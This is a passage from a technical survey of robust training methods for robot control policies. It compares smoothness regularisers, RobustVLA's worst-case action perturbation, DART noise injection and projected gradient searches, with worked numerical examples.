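Also in 2020, Shen, Li and colleagues proposed almost the same penalty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, mainly so that policies would learn from less data. They argue that physical systems usually change smoothly from state to state, so similar states should call for similar actions. Penalizing abrupt changes in action rules out many of the functions a large network could represent, which makes a good policy easier to find. It also makes the policy more robust to errors in the measured state.

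Their regulariser is

E[max 𝒟(π(s), π(ŝ))]

where ŝ lies within ε of s in a chosen norm, and 𝒟 depends on the policy. For deterministic policies it is the squared Euclidean distance ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂², where SA-DDPG uses the plain distance. For stochastic policies it is the Jeffreys divergence, the average of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p). When the two Gaussians have the same covariance, both directions give ½mᵀΣ⁻¹m, so the Jeffreys divergence equals the SA-PPO penalty. They differ when the noise changes with the state. If the mean stays where it is but σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 under the perturbation, the KL divergence is 0.32 in one direction and 0.81 in the other, and the Jeffreys divergence is 0.56.

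Shen and colleagues also choose the states according to the algorithm. With trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO, they average over states that the current policy visits. With DDPG, they average over stored experience collected by a more exploratory policy. A penalty makes the policy steadier only around the states included in the average. In another variant, they penalise the critic instead of the policy, using the squared change in the critic's estimate when the state is perturbed and the action stays the same. A smooth critic may lead to a smooth policy, but this penalty does not directly limit how much the action shifts.

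They trace the idea to robust statistics, where local shift sensitivity describes how strongly a small change in one data point affects an estimate. They list a 2019 paper by Zhang and others, probably the TRADES paper, among works with similar regularisers but different aims. They do not present their regulariser as an extension of the one in that paper, so the two are best described as structurally similar.

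### Matched clean and perturbed branches in flow matching

In a flow-matching policy, the network outputs a velocity rather than an action or the mean of a Gaussian, so *BRIDGE-WA* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares velocities. It adds a module to a VLA to predict how the scene will change, and the policy uses these predictions to generate a chunk of actions. During training, the network processes each demonstration in two branches, one with the clean observation and one with an altered observation.

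Both branches use the same recorded actions A, the same noise sample z and the same time τ. Without this matching, the comparison would be meaningless. If A = 0.6, a noise sample of −0.4 has the target velocity 1.0, while a sample of 0.2 has the target 0.4. Two branches with different noise would thus disagree by 0.6 even if they received identical observations and made no mistakes. With matched noise and time, any remaining difference comes from the change in the observation. (Bai and colleagues use the opposite sign convention, z − A, which makes no difference here.)

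The part of their loss that concerns actions is

(1 − α)‖v − (A − z)‖² + α‖ṽ − (A − z)‖² + ρ·SmoothL1(ṽ, v)

where v is the velocity from the clean branch and ṽ the one from the altered branch. SmoothL1 grows with the square of small differences and in proportion to large ones. The weight ρ increases during training. The full consistency loss also includes similar penalties on internal features, and a separate loss trains the scene predictions.

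Bai and colleagues treat the clean velocity v as a fixed target in the consistency term, so this term's gradient reaches the network only through the altered branch. In the published TRADES algorithm, the gradient also flows through the clean branch. Because the two branches share weights, a change made for one can still affect the other.

The alterations are mostly mild and random: changes in colour and lighting, rephrased instructions and small errors in the robot's measured position. Another perturbation moves the visual features inside the network one step, proportional in size to the features, in the direction that increases the error against the recorded action. Bai and colleagues do not search a norm ball for the worst case, and the step is not chosen to increase the difference between the branches.

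The loss resembles adversarial logit pairing more than TRADES for these reasons, and because it also compares the altered branch with the recorded actions. Bai and colleagues do not cite TRADES. They report higher success rates than the underlying VLAs under changed camera views and lighting, but none of their ablations removes only the consistency term, so its contribution is unknown.

Steady velocities also do not guarantee steady actions. Suppose the two velocities never differ by more than 0.05 at the same point x. If the velocity did not depend on x, ten steps of 0.1 would lead to actions at most 0.05 apart. But the two paths separate after the first step, and from then on the network computes their velocities at different points. If the velocity can change by 2 per unit of x, the same ten steps can widen the gap to 0.13. Near a point where paths split between two actions, such as grasping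 a cup from the left or the right, a small early difference could send the two paths to different grasps.

The table sets the designs side by side, with the policy's shift written as π(s) − π(ŝ) or, for Gaussian policies, as m.

| Design | Distance | What changes | States in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | ½mᵀΣ⁻¹m | State measurements, worst case in a ball | Trajectories of the current policy |
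| SA-DDPG | ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂, times a constant | State measurements, worst case in a ball | Sampled batches |
| Shen and colleagues, stochastic policy | Jeffreys divergence | State measurements, worst case in a ball | States visited by the current policy |
| Shen and colleagues, deterministic policy | ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂² | State measurements, worst case in a ball | Stored experience of an exploratory policy |
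| BRIDGE-WA | SmoothL1 between velocities | Images, instruction and robot state, mild changes; visual features, one gradient step | Human demonstrations |

As the last column shows, the average in reinforcement learning includes states that the policy reached through its own mistakes, which the human demonstrations behind BRIDGE-WA rarely contain. Bai and colleagues give more weight to rare states and abrupt movements in the demonstrations, but they do not generate recoveries that the demonstrations lack.

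### The robustness weight as a Lagrange multiplier

All these designs need a robustness weight β, and its useful size depends on the task. For SA-DDPG, Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 3 on two small control tasks and from 30 to 1,000 on the others. A value of β can't be interpreted on its own because it depends on the scale of the rewards, the number of action dimensions and the choice of distance.

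Andam and colleagues show how to read such a weight. Suppose we want the highest return J(π) among all policies whose instability C(π) is at most a tolerance Δ. The standard method for such problems combines the goal and the constraint into

J(π) − β(C(π) − Δ)

where β ≥ 0 is called a Lagrange multiplier. If β is fixed, the product βΔ is a constant and has no influence on which policy is best. What remains is J(π) − βC(π), which is ordinary regularised training with its sign reversed. A fixed robustness weight is thus a fixed Lagrange multiplier.

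Every fixed weight β therefore implies a tolerance, which is the instability C of the policy that maximises J − βC. No other policy with the same or lower instability can have a higher return J, because it would also score higher on the combined objective. The tolerance is known only after training. For some tolerances, however, no fixed weight leads to the best policy.

The alternative is to choose the tolerance and let training find the weight. After each round of experience, the algorithm updates

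β ← max(0, β + ν(C(π) − Δ))

with a small step size ν. The weight goes up while the policy is less stable than the tolerance allows, and down once it is stable enough. Andam and colleagues set Δ to a fraction η of the current return, so η = 0.2 is meant to accept a 20 per cent loss under attack. They use this rule in two of their three methods. The third sets no tolerance and instead requires that the worst-case return should not fall from one update to the next.

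Nobody can measure the true worst-case loss during training, so C(π) has to be one of the upper bounds. RaC-SA uses the total variation bound given above. RaC-Radial adds a term from an earlier algorithm, Radial. This term evaluates the ordinary training loss as if an adversary had made good actions as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible. It resembles an adversarial loss because it measures how good the perturbed behaviour is rather than how far it has moved. The corresponding bound contains both this term and the total variation distance, and Andam and colleagues think this explains why adding the state-adversarial regulariser makes Radial more robust.

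Because the bounds are so loose, the tolerance η should not be taken quite literally. Suppose the current return is 100, the largest reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. A tolerance of 20 per cent then allows a bound of 20, which requires an average total variation distance of at most 0.001. Enforcing that limit would make the policy ignore almost everything it observes. Andam and colleagues therefore soften the constraint. They estimate the largest reward and similar constants from recent experience, leave out the terms for the change between successive policies, and rescale the gradient of the constraint to the same length as the gradient of the return, so that β sets only their relative influence on the policy.

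With these changes the methods train stably, but they no longer guarantee the tolerance. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the RaC-Radial policy trained with η = 0.2 lost about 42 per cent of its episode return under one of the attacks. A stricter tolerance did not always produce a more robust policy. The user still has to try several values of η, although a fraction of the return is easier to choose than a weight that may be anywhere between 0.1 and 1,000.

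## Training against worst-case noise on the action itself

A motor error arises after the policy has computed its action, so making the policy respond more steadily to images cannot remove it. RobustVLA therefore also perturbs the action during training (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*). Training uses recorded demonstrations, so no robot carries out the perturbed action, and the perturbation changes only the values used to compute the flow-matching loss.

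### How the output term works

Take one demonstration with observation o and action A, a noise sample z and a time τ. Ordinary flow matching computes the point x = τA + (1 − τ)z and trains the network's velocity there towards A − z. RobustVLA's output term repeats the calculation with a shifted action:

1. Add a perturbation δ to the recorded action, with no component larger than ε. The action becomes A + δ.
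2. Recompute the point on the line between noise and action. It moves from x to x + τδ.
3. Recompute the target velocity, which becomes A + δ − z.
4. Search for the δ that makes the squared error between the network's velocity and this new target as large as possible.
5. Multiply that error by the robustness weight β and add it to the clean loss.

The observation o stays the same throughout. The loss for one sample is

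‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − z)‖² + β max ‖v(x + τδ, τ, o) − (A + δ − z)‖²

Guo and colleagues write λ_out for β and set it to 1. In one dimension, with A = 0.6, z = −0.4 and τ = 0.5, the clean point is 0.1 and the target is 1.0. Adding a perturbation of 0.03 to A moves the point to 0.115 and the target to 1.03.

The paper's formula for the error has a sign error. Its target u is noise minus action, so shifting the action by δ changes the target to u − δ and the error to v − u + δ. The paper states the new target correctly but prints the error as v − u − δ, which would combine the point for A + δ with the target for A − δ. Implementers can avoid the problem by recomputing the target from the shifted action, as in step 3.

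The paper also writes the maximum outside the average over noise samples z and times τ, which would require the same δ for all of them. Its pseudocode draws z and τ before searching for δ, so δ can adapt to that draw. The pseudocode version gives a stronger adversary, and the calculations below assume it.

Ideally, δ would be the action error that most reduces the robot's chance of success, but that can't be computed from recordings. Guo and colleagues use the flow-matching error instead, because demonstrated actions usually succeed. They support this choice by reporting a correlation of −0.953 between the worst-case flow-matching loss and success under action noise (p < 0.05). With a correlation that strong, four models are enough to reach this significance level. The correlation is also across whole models, so it doesn't show whether the δ with the largest loss does the most damage in a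 given situation. The flow-matching loss counts a sideways error of 1.5 mm the same in free space, where it is harmless, as at the rim of a cup, where it may make the task fail.

### The relation to TRADES

Guo and colleagues call this a TRADES objective. It does keep the two-part form, with a clean loss, a worst-case term and a weight between them. But the worst-case term in TRADES is a consistency term between two outputs of the network. Its counterpart here would be

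‖v(x + τδ, τ, o) − v(x, τ, o)‖²

RobustVLA instead measures the error against the shifted target A + δ − z, so its term is an adversarial loss. If a poorly trained network outputs a velocity of 0.5 everywhere and the clean target is 1.0, the consistency term is zero, but RobustVLA's term is 0.53² = 0.2809. This is slightly more than the clean loss of 0.25, and it pushes the network towards the demonstrated action.

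The mixture of clean and adversarial loss is the closest classifier objective to RobustVLA's, but it keeps the label fixed, while RobustVLA's label moves with the perturbation. At τ = 0 only the label moves, because the point is pure noise and does not depend on the action.

Guo and colleagues justify their choice by saying that TRADES gives the optimal trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The theorem behind TRADES does not show this even for classifiers, since it only bounds the robust error and does not determine the best β.

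### Tokenised actions and perturbed inputs

OpenVLA outputs each action dimension as one of 256 bins. Guo and colleagues perturb the action before assigning it to a bin, choosing the perturbation that most increases the cross-entropy. In each dimension, the perturbed action must stay in its original bin or an adjacent one, so each dimension has at most three possible labels and a seven-dimensional action has at most 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. This limit on the perturbation is tighter than the radius of 0.03 used for π0, which spans almost four bins.

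With β = 1, this variant's loss is lowest when the network is only 50 per cent confident in an action that every demonstration agrees on. This follows from a short calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose the network gives probability p to the demonstrated bin and q to each of its two neighbours. As long as q is smaller than p, the worst label is a neighbour, and the loss is −ln p − ln q. With p + 2q = 1, the minimum is at p = 0.5 and q = 0.25. A robot that always takes the most probable bin would still carry out the demonstrated action, but one that samples from the probabilities would pick a neighbour half the time.

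RobustVLA's input term changes the observation and keeps the original target A − z, so it too is an adversarial loss term, unlike the comparison between two velocities that Bai and colleagues use. The perturbations include image noise, rotated images and reworded instructions. A bandit algorithm, which balances options that have paid off against options it has rarely tried, selects one kind at each training step. A perturbation's score is the amount by which it recently raised the flow-matching loss, plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the algorithm has picked it. A gradient search then adds a small worst-case disturbance to the image. (The pseudocode updates the scores with the negative of the loss, which, if taken literally as a reward, would favour the least harmful perturbation.)

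### If only the target moved

Two calculations, neither from Guo and colleagues, help show how the output term affects the network. The simpler one ignores the shift in the point x and lets δ change only the target. This simplification is exact at τ = 0.

Let r = v − (A − z) be the residual, the error that the network makes on the clean sample. The perturbed error is r − δ. Each component of δ can take any value between −ε and ε, so the worst choice is always ε in the direction opposite to the residual. The largest loss is

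Σ(|rᵢ| + ε)² = Σrᵢ² + 2εΣ|rᵢ| + dε²

where d is the number of components. The last part is a constant, so what the perturbation adds to training is a penalty of 2ε times the absolute residual.

For r = (0.01, −0.20) and ε = 0.03, the clean loss is 0.0001 + 0.0400 = 0.0401. The worst-case loss is 0.04² + 0.23² = 0.0545. Of the excess of 0.0144, the small residual accounts for 0.0015 and the large one for 0.0129. The excess grows linearly with the residual, where the clean loss grows with its square. The pull on the network's output, which is the gradient of the loss, changes accordingly:

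| Residual | Pull from the clean loss | Pull from the worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The gradient for the small residual is four times as large as before, while the gradient for the large one grows by only 15 per cent. As with the unsquared penalty in SA-DDPG, the gradient does not vanish near the target. Its magnitude never falls below 2ε, so the term favours precise imitation of the demonstrated action.

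### When the noisy action moves too

For τ above zero, the perturbation also shifts the network's input to x + τδ. Suppose the training data contain a single action A for the observation o. Then the clean loss has an exact solution, in which the network always heads for A and arrives at τ = 1:

v(x, τ, o) = (A − x)/(1 − τ)

At a clean sample this equals A − z, so the clean loss is zero. At the perturbed point it equals A − z − τδ/(1 − τ), while the target is A − z + δ, so the two differ by δ/(1 − τ). In the example with A = 0.6, the perturbed point was 0.115 and the perturbed target was 1.03. The exact field there is (0.6 − 0.115)/0.5 = 0.97, so the error is 0.06, twice the perturbation.

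The error grows with τ because the field still heads for A and the shifted target for A + δ. The less time remains, the larger the difference in velocity must be for the two to end up δ apart. For one component and δ = 0.03:

| τ | Error, δ/(1 − τ) | Squared error in RobustVLA's term | Consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0729 |

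A network that fits the clean data perfectly therefore has a positive robust loss, so no network can bring both terms to zero. A true consistency term would conflict with the clean loss in the same way for every τ above zero, because a velocity field that leads to A must give different velocities at different points.

The conflict need not make the policy less accurate, however. The exact field's error has the same size for δ and −δ, so the worst case pulls equally in both directions. To see when training would gain by giving up the exact field, suppose that the network removes only a share 1 − s of the noise, with velocity A − (1 − s)z on clean samples. In one dimension, the largest error under perturbation is then

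ε(1 − sτ)/(1 − τ) + s|z|

The first part falls as s increases and the second rises. Since |z| averages about 0.8, with ε = 0.03 a small positive s lowers their sum only when τ is above about 0.96. The robust term therefore favors a flatter field near the end of the path and the exact field at earlier times. The ten-step sampler of π0 evaluates the network at τ = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, so it never reaches the region where the two terms are minimized by different fields. But the network uses the same weights for all τ, so training at late times can still affect its output at earlier ones.

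The robust loss therefore depends on the distribution of τ. Machado and colleagues favour noisy samples, as π0 does. If τ follows a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution in the time direction that Guo and colleagues print, about 15 per cent of training samples have τ above 0.9. If time is reversed, so that noisy samples are more common, about 3 per cent do. In both cases the average of 1/(1 − τ)² is infinite unless the code keeps τ away from 1, so a few samples with τ near 1 can dominate the robust loss.

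The exact field also gives no guidance in the search for δ, because every perturbation with components of ±ε gives the same squared error, whichever way it would move the hand. A chunk with 350 components has 2³⁵⁰ such perturbations, and the loss does not indicate which of them would make the robot miss the cup.

### Three readings of the term

Guo and colleagues interpret their output term as adversarial training, as label smoothing and as a penalty on outliers. The two calculations support some of these interpretations more strongly than others.

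The term is literally adversarial training, because each step searches for a harmful perturbation and then trains on it. Guo and colleagues say this matches both the clean and the noisy action distribution, which prepares the model for noise at test time. But a policy that reproduced the noisy distribution would output A + δ instead of A, and the motor would then add its own error. If both errors were independent and uniform between −0.03 and 0.03, the total would have a standard deviation of 0.024, compared with 0.017 for the motor alone. According to the second calculation, worst-case training mostly avoids this because it leaves the exact field unchanged for most of the path, so any benefit must come from something other than imitating noisy actions.

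They also argue that the shifted input makes the velocity field smoother. The calculation supports this near τ = 1, where a very steep field has a large robust error. At earlier times, the term does not train the network toward a constant output, because its target moves with δ. A network with no error at x would have to change its velocity by exactly δ to have none at x + τδ.

Label smoothing, a technique from classification, lowers the correct class's label slightly from 100 per cent and divides the remainder among the other classes. The tokenised variant has much the same effect, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. For continuous actions the comparison is weaker. At τ = 0, zero-mean random noise would add a constant to the squared error and leave the best output unchanged, whereas worst-case noise adds the penalty 2ε|r|, which ties the network more closely to each label. Guo and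 colleagues expect more stochastic behaviour that covers a wider range of plausible actions, but neither calculation shows this over the range of τ that the sampler uses.

The outlier interpretation is the weakest. Guo and colleagues say that δ amplifies any mismatch quadratically, but the extra penalty in the first calculation is linear. Large residuals do receive a larger extra penalty in absolute terms, but their share of the total falls. Suppose nine of ten demonstrations at the same observation have the action 0 and the tenth has 1. At τ = 0, the clean loss leads to an output corresponding to 0.1, the robust term alone to 0.076, and the two together, with β = 1, to 0.088. The robust term therefore reduces the influence of the unusual demonstration. This is welcome if the demonstration was a mistake, but it is the opposite of giving more weight to cases that the model fits badly.

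### The missing recovery states

The main objection to the output term is that it never changes the observation. Suppose a gripper is directly above a cup and the demonstrator moves it straight down, so the recorded sideways movement is 0. The output term pairs the same image with a sideways movement of 0.03 or −0.03. After a real motor error of 0.03, the next image shows the gripper to one side of the cup, and the right response is to move back. The training sample has the mistake as its label and includes neither the image that follows the mistake nor the correction.

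How much this matters depends on how strongly the policy already corrects. Let e be the sideways distance from the correct path, and suppose the policy moves back by a share k of that distance at each step while a drifted motor adds δ. Then

e_next = (1 − k)e + δ

If k is positive, the distance settles at δ/k. The offset of 1.5 millimetres a step would leave an uncorrected hand 7.5 centimetres off after 50 steps. With the same offset, a policy with k = 0.5 ends up 3 millimetres off, and one with k = 0.1 ends up about 15 millimetres off. How well a policy resists a constant offset therefore depends on k, which it learns from observations where e is not zero. Demonstrations contain some of these observations because human hands are not perfectly steady, but the output term adds none.

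*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds the noise earlier, while the demonstrator is controlling the robot. The robot executes the demonstrator's chosen action plus random noise, so the hand drifts and the demonstrator corrects it. The recording pairs each drifted state with the demonstrator's intended action, without the noise. In the cup example, the data now include an image of the hand to one side, paired with a movement back.

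The noise should resemble the errors the trained robot will make, which are unknown before training. DART therefore alternates between collecting demonstrations and training the robot. After each round, it compares the robot's actions with the demonstrator's and estimates the covariance of the difference, which shows the directions in which the robot tends to err. It then scales this covariance so that the expected total squared error over a task of T steps equals α, a guess at the final robot's error. With T = 50 and α = 0.5, the variances at each step must sum to 0.01, so noise confined to one dimension would have a standard deviation of 0.1.

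The theory behind DART bounds the extra loss that arises because the robot visits different states from the demonstrator:

extra loss ≤ T√(KL/2)

Here the loss per step lies between 0 and 1, and KL is the divergence between the robot's trajectories and those of the noisy demonstrator. Laskey and colleagues prove that whenever the robot makes errors, injecting Gaussian noise makes this divergence lower than it would be with a deterministic demonstrator. The result gives little guidance on how much noise is best, because with continuous actions a deterministic demonstrator never produces the robot's slightly different action, so the divergence without noise is infinite and any finite value is an improvement. The bound is also loose. The total loss can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only if KL is below 2. If the robot's policy is equally noisy, a deviation of 0.05 with σ = 0.1 adds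 0.125 to KL at each step, and KL reaches 2 after 16 steps.

DART's experiments are more persuasive. When four people taught a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object, DART performed 62 per cent better on average than behaviour cloning. On a simulated humanoid, the injected noise lowered the demonstrator's reward by only 5 per cent during data collection. The alternative, DAgger, lets the robot act and has the demonstrator label the states it reaches, and its policies earned 80 per cent less reward than the demonstrator during training. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) later built on DART's noise injection and bound to train more flexible policies.

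DART has drawbacks that RobustVLA avoids. It needs new demonstrations, while RobustVLA can use existing recordings, which matters for a VLA because its training dataset is large and expensive to collect again. DART's proof also assumes that the noise does not affect the demonstrator's choices, which Laskey and colleagues admit may not hold for people. DART brings no benefit if the robot can imitate the demonstrator perfectly from enough data.

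*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even when the demonstrator and the learned policy are both simple. This is worse than the quadratic growth that Guo and colleagues cite. If the system may be unstable, so that small deviations grow by themselves, no method that learns only from fixed recordings, including RobustVLA, can avoid exponential growth in every case. Avoiding it can then require changing the data. The same paper shows that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

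*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and studies noise injection as perhaps the simplest way to spread the data. For stable systems, however, it finds that action chunking can be enough, and notes that controlling the position of a robot's hand usually provides this stability. An arm whose low-level controller holds each position is therefore not the worst case in these theorems. Errors in the task can still persist, since a knocked-over bowl does not right itself.

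### Learning under action noise in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning generates recovery states as a matter of course. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two kinds of disturbance. With additive noise, the policy picks an action a, an adversary picks ā, and the robot executes

(1 − α)a + αā

This resembles a steady force or a body heavier than expected. In the other version, the robot executes a with probability 1 − α and ā otherwise, which is closer to a sudden push. Both versions train the policy to maximize its return against the worst-case adversary.

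In practice, Tessler and colleagues train one network for the policy, another for the adversary, and a critic for their combined actions. The adversary therefore learns which disturbances lower the return over the rest of the task, whereas RobustVLA's δ only maximises an imitation error at one moment. They also use larger disturbances, mostly with α = 0.1. For actions between −1 and 1, this can shift an action of zero by 0.1, more than three times RobustVLA's training radius.

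They also prove that with additive noise the best policy may have to be random. A one-step example of our own shows why. Let the reward be the distance |u| of the executed action u from zero, as if there were an obstacle at zero, with α = 0.1. If a policy always chooses 1, the adversary can choose −1, and the reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. No other fixed choice does better. A policy that picks 1 or −1 with equal probability earns 0.9 on average, because the adversary's choice cannot depend on which action was picked. This gives some support to Guo and colleagues' idea that stochastic behaviour can be more robust. But in RobustVLA's training, the search is given the demonstrated action and the noise sample before it picks δ, so the training does not reward unpredictability.

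Tessler and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the recovery objection. They kept the robust training rule but removed the adversary while the policy collected data. With additive noise, most of the improvement remained, and collecting data under disturbance added only a little stability. With sudden replacement of the action, the improvement required both the rule and the disturbed data. Changing the training rule can therefore make a policy more robust even if the adversary never moves the robot. The comparison with RobustVLA is imperfect because Tessler's policies still explored with random noise and learnt from their own mistakes, and their critic still accounted for future disturbances.

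On a pole-balancing task, robust training with sudden replacement did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that too strong an adversary prevents the policy from learning the task at all, or that settings tuned on another task did not suit this one. The additive version was more sensitive to its settings, and the convergence proof for their algorithm covers only the replacement version.

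Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to make VLAs more robust to disturbances, including errors in the executed action. Their method is also called RobustVLA, but it is unrelated to the output term described here.

Guo and colleagues write that the training data "seldom contain recovery demonstrations" and that action noise inevitably takes the robot to unfamiliar states. They explain that training on clean and perturbed actions helps because it smooths the policy's behaviour and keeps single errors from accumulating. The first calculation suggests a more specific mechanism, in which the constant pull on small residuals could make the policy more precise where it has data. The robot could then tolerate more error from its motors without having learned to recover.

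Their ablations are compatible with this, since the output term alone raised success under every kind of action noise they tested. But the input term alone also helped, and under a constant action offset it achieved more than half of the output term's gain, even though its training included no perturbed actions. Success rates cannot distinguish greater precision from better recovery. To tell them apart, someone would have to take policies trained with and without the output term, displace the hand between two action chunks, and measure how far the next chunk moves it back.

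## Finding the worst perturbation with projected gradient steps

Each of the robust objectives above contains a maximum over a ball of perturbations. No known method computes this maximum exactly for a large network at every training step, so training uses the worst perturbation found by a short search. The search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which here increases the loss despite its name.

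### The procedure

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, a step size α and K steps, one training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of data and, for flow matching, a noise sample z and a time τ. Hold the network's weights fixed.
2. Choose a random starting perturbation δ inside the ball.
3. Compute the robust term at δ (a forward pass) and its gradient with respect to δ (a backward pass).
4. Add α to every component of δ whose gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
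5. Clip every component to the range from −ε to ε.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been K updates.
7. Hold δ fixed, compute the full loss, and change the network's weights to lower it.

Clipping is the projection in the method's name because it replaces δ with the nearest point in the cube. The step uses only the signs of the gradient's components because a loss that is nearly linear in δ is highest at a corner of the cube, and the signs determine which corner.

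Take a two-dimensional action A = (0.6, 0.2) with noise z = (−0.4, 0.6) and τ = 0.5. The clean point is (0.1, 0.4) and the target velocity is (1.0, −0.4). Suppose the network outputs (1.02, −0.45), so its residual is (0.02, −0.05). Suppose also that each component of its velocity falls by 2 per unit of the same component of the input, as in the exact field at this time. RobustVLA's action term moves the input by 0.5δ, which lowers the velocity by δ, and raises the target by δ. The error is therefore (0.02 − 2δ₁, −0.05 − 2δ₂), and the gradient of its square with respect to δ is −4 times the error. With ε = 0.03, α = 0.01 and K = 3, one search looks like this:

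| | δ | Error | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−0.012, −0.018) | (0.044, −0.014) | 0.0021 | (−0.176, 0.056) |
| Step 1 | (−0.022, −0.008) | (0.064, −0.034) | 0.0053 | (−0.256, 0.136) |
| Step 2 | (−0.030, 0.002) | (0.080, −0.054) | 0.0093 | (−0.320, 0.216) |
| Step 3 | (−0.030, 0.012) | (0.080, −0.074) | 0.0119 | (−0.320, 0.296) |

In step 2 the first component would have reached −0.032, so the algorithm clips it to −0.03. The second component moves in the right direction at every step, but the search ends before it reaches 0.03. The true worst case is the corner (−0.03, 0.03), where the squared error is 0.0185. The perturbation found by the search produces about 64 per cent of that error. The weight update then moves the network's output at the perturbed input (0.085, 0.406) from (1.05, −0.462) towards (0.97, −0.388).

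### Where the search starts

A consistency term is zero when δ is zero, because the clean and perturbed outputs are then identical. It cannot be negative, so this is its minimum and the gradient there is zero. A search that started at the clean point would stay there. Zhang, Xing and colleagues therefore start TRADES from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. This tiny shift is enough, since a signed step has full length however small the gradient is. (The unsquared distance in SA-DDPG has a kink at the clean point instead of a flat bottom, so it has no gradient there and also needs a shifted start.)

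RobustVLA's action term is an adversarial loss that equals the ordinary squared error at δ = 0. Its gradient there is generally nonzero unless the network already fits the sample perfectly. In the example, the gradient is (−0.08, 0.20). Three steps from zero reach the true worst case, (−0.03, 0.03), while the random start made this search weaker.

Random starts can still help when the loss has several peaks. If the first component had started above 0.01, its gradient would have been positive, and it would have climbed to the lower peak at 0.03, where its error is −0.04 instead of 0.08. A start drawn uniformly from the ball has a one in three chance of this. Extra steps cannot move the search off the lower peak, but a second search from another start can find the higher one. Searching once from zero and once from a random point, then keeping the δ with the higher loss, would improve RobustVLA's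 action term with little extra computation.

### RobustVLA's three steps

Guo and colleagues use the same radius, step size and number of steps as the example. Three steps of 0.01 move a component by at most 0.03, but the ball is 0.06 wide, so a component that starts on the wrong side of the center cannot reach the opposite face.

| Search | Radius | Steps | Largest movement | Width of the ball |
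|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10 of 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| RobustVLA, actions | 0.03 | 3 of 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| RobustVLA, images | 8/255 | 3 of 2/255 | 6/255 | 16/255 |

The TRADES search starts near the centre of the ball, so it needs to travel only about one radius to reach the edge, but its steps can carry it the full diameter. RobustVLA's image search cannot reach the edge even from the centre.

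The pseudocode for RobustVLA does not specify the distribution of the random start. If it is uniform and a component's gradient keeps the same sign, half of all starts reach the correct face. The rest end between 0 and 0.03, so the average final position is 0.0225, three quarters of the radius. In a chunk of 350 numbers, about 175 would not reach the correct face. This shortfall disappears as the network approaches the exact field, because every corner is then equally bad and each component moves to the face nearer its start.

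Taken literally, the pseudocode would train on an even weaker perturbation. Each step computes the loss and then updates δ, so the loss added to the training objective after the third update is the one computed before it. The third update would then have no effect on that loss, which in the example would be 0.0093 instead of 0.0119. Recomputing the loss after the last update avoids this.

Guo and colleagues recommend more steps where memory and time allow, but their ablations vary the radius, not the number of steps. Doubling the radius to 0.06 barely changed average success under action noise, which was 53.2 per cent compared with 53.3. They do not say whether they also doubled the step size. If it stayed at 0.01, a search from the centre would still have reached only 0.03, and the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of a stronger adversary.

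The search also fits δ to a single draw of z and τ. Suppose two noise samples for the same action give residuals of 0.02 and −0.02 at τ = 0.5, with the same slope as before. Separate searches can find δ = −0.03 for one and δ = 0.03 for the other, each giving a squared error of 0.0064. A single δ for both can give an average squared error of at most 0.0040. A drifted motor resembles the single δ because its error does not depend on the noise sample the policy used to generate the action. Averaging the gradient over several draws would bring the search closer to a real disturbance, but would require proportionally more computation.

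### What the search costs

Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass per training step. RobustVLA's action search adds three of each, and the final loss at the chosen δ adds one more of each. The image search and its loss add another four of each. If the implementation recomputes both losses after the search, the total is nine forward and nine backward passes per step. The bandit algorithm that selects the kind of input perturbation needs no extra passes because it reuses losses that training has already computed.

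The passes require different amounts of computation. In π0, the features computed from images and instruction do not depend on the action, so an efficient implementation could compute them once and repeat only the action expert, the 300-million-parameter part of the network that produces the velocity. But the image search has to send gradients through the whole model back to the pixels. The search takes place only in training, so it does not slow the robot down. Guo and colleagues measured about 11 seconds of inference per episode, comparable to the original π0. For image classifiers, Zhang, Xing and colleagues describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

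### Other ways to solve the inner problem

The penalty that SA-PPO puts on Gaussian policies is a consistency term, so it has the same zero gradient at the clean state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds fresh random noise at every step:

ŝ ← proj(ŝ + η∇ + √(2η/b) ξ)

Here ∇ is the gradient of the penalty at ŝ, η the step size, ξ standard Gaussian noise, b a constant that controls the strength of the noise, and proj the return to the allowed set. The paper prints a minus sign before the gradient, which would lower the penalty instead of raising it. The noise moves the search off the clean state and can carry it out of shallow local peaks. Ten steps were enough in the paper's experiments, and training time grew much less than tenfold because simulating the robot took up most of it in many tasks.

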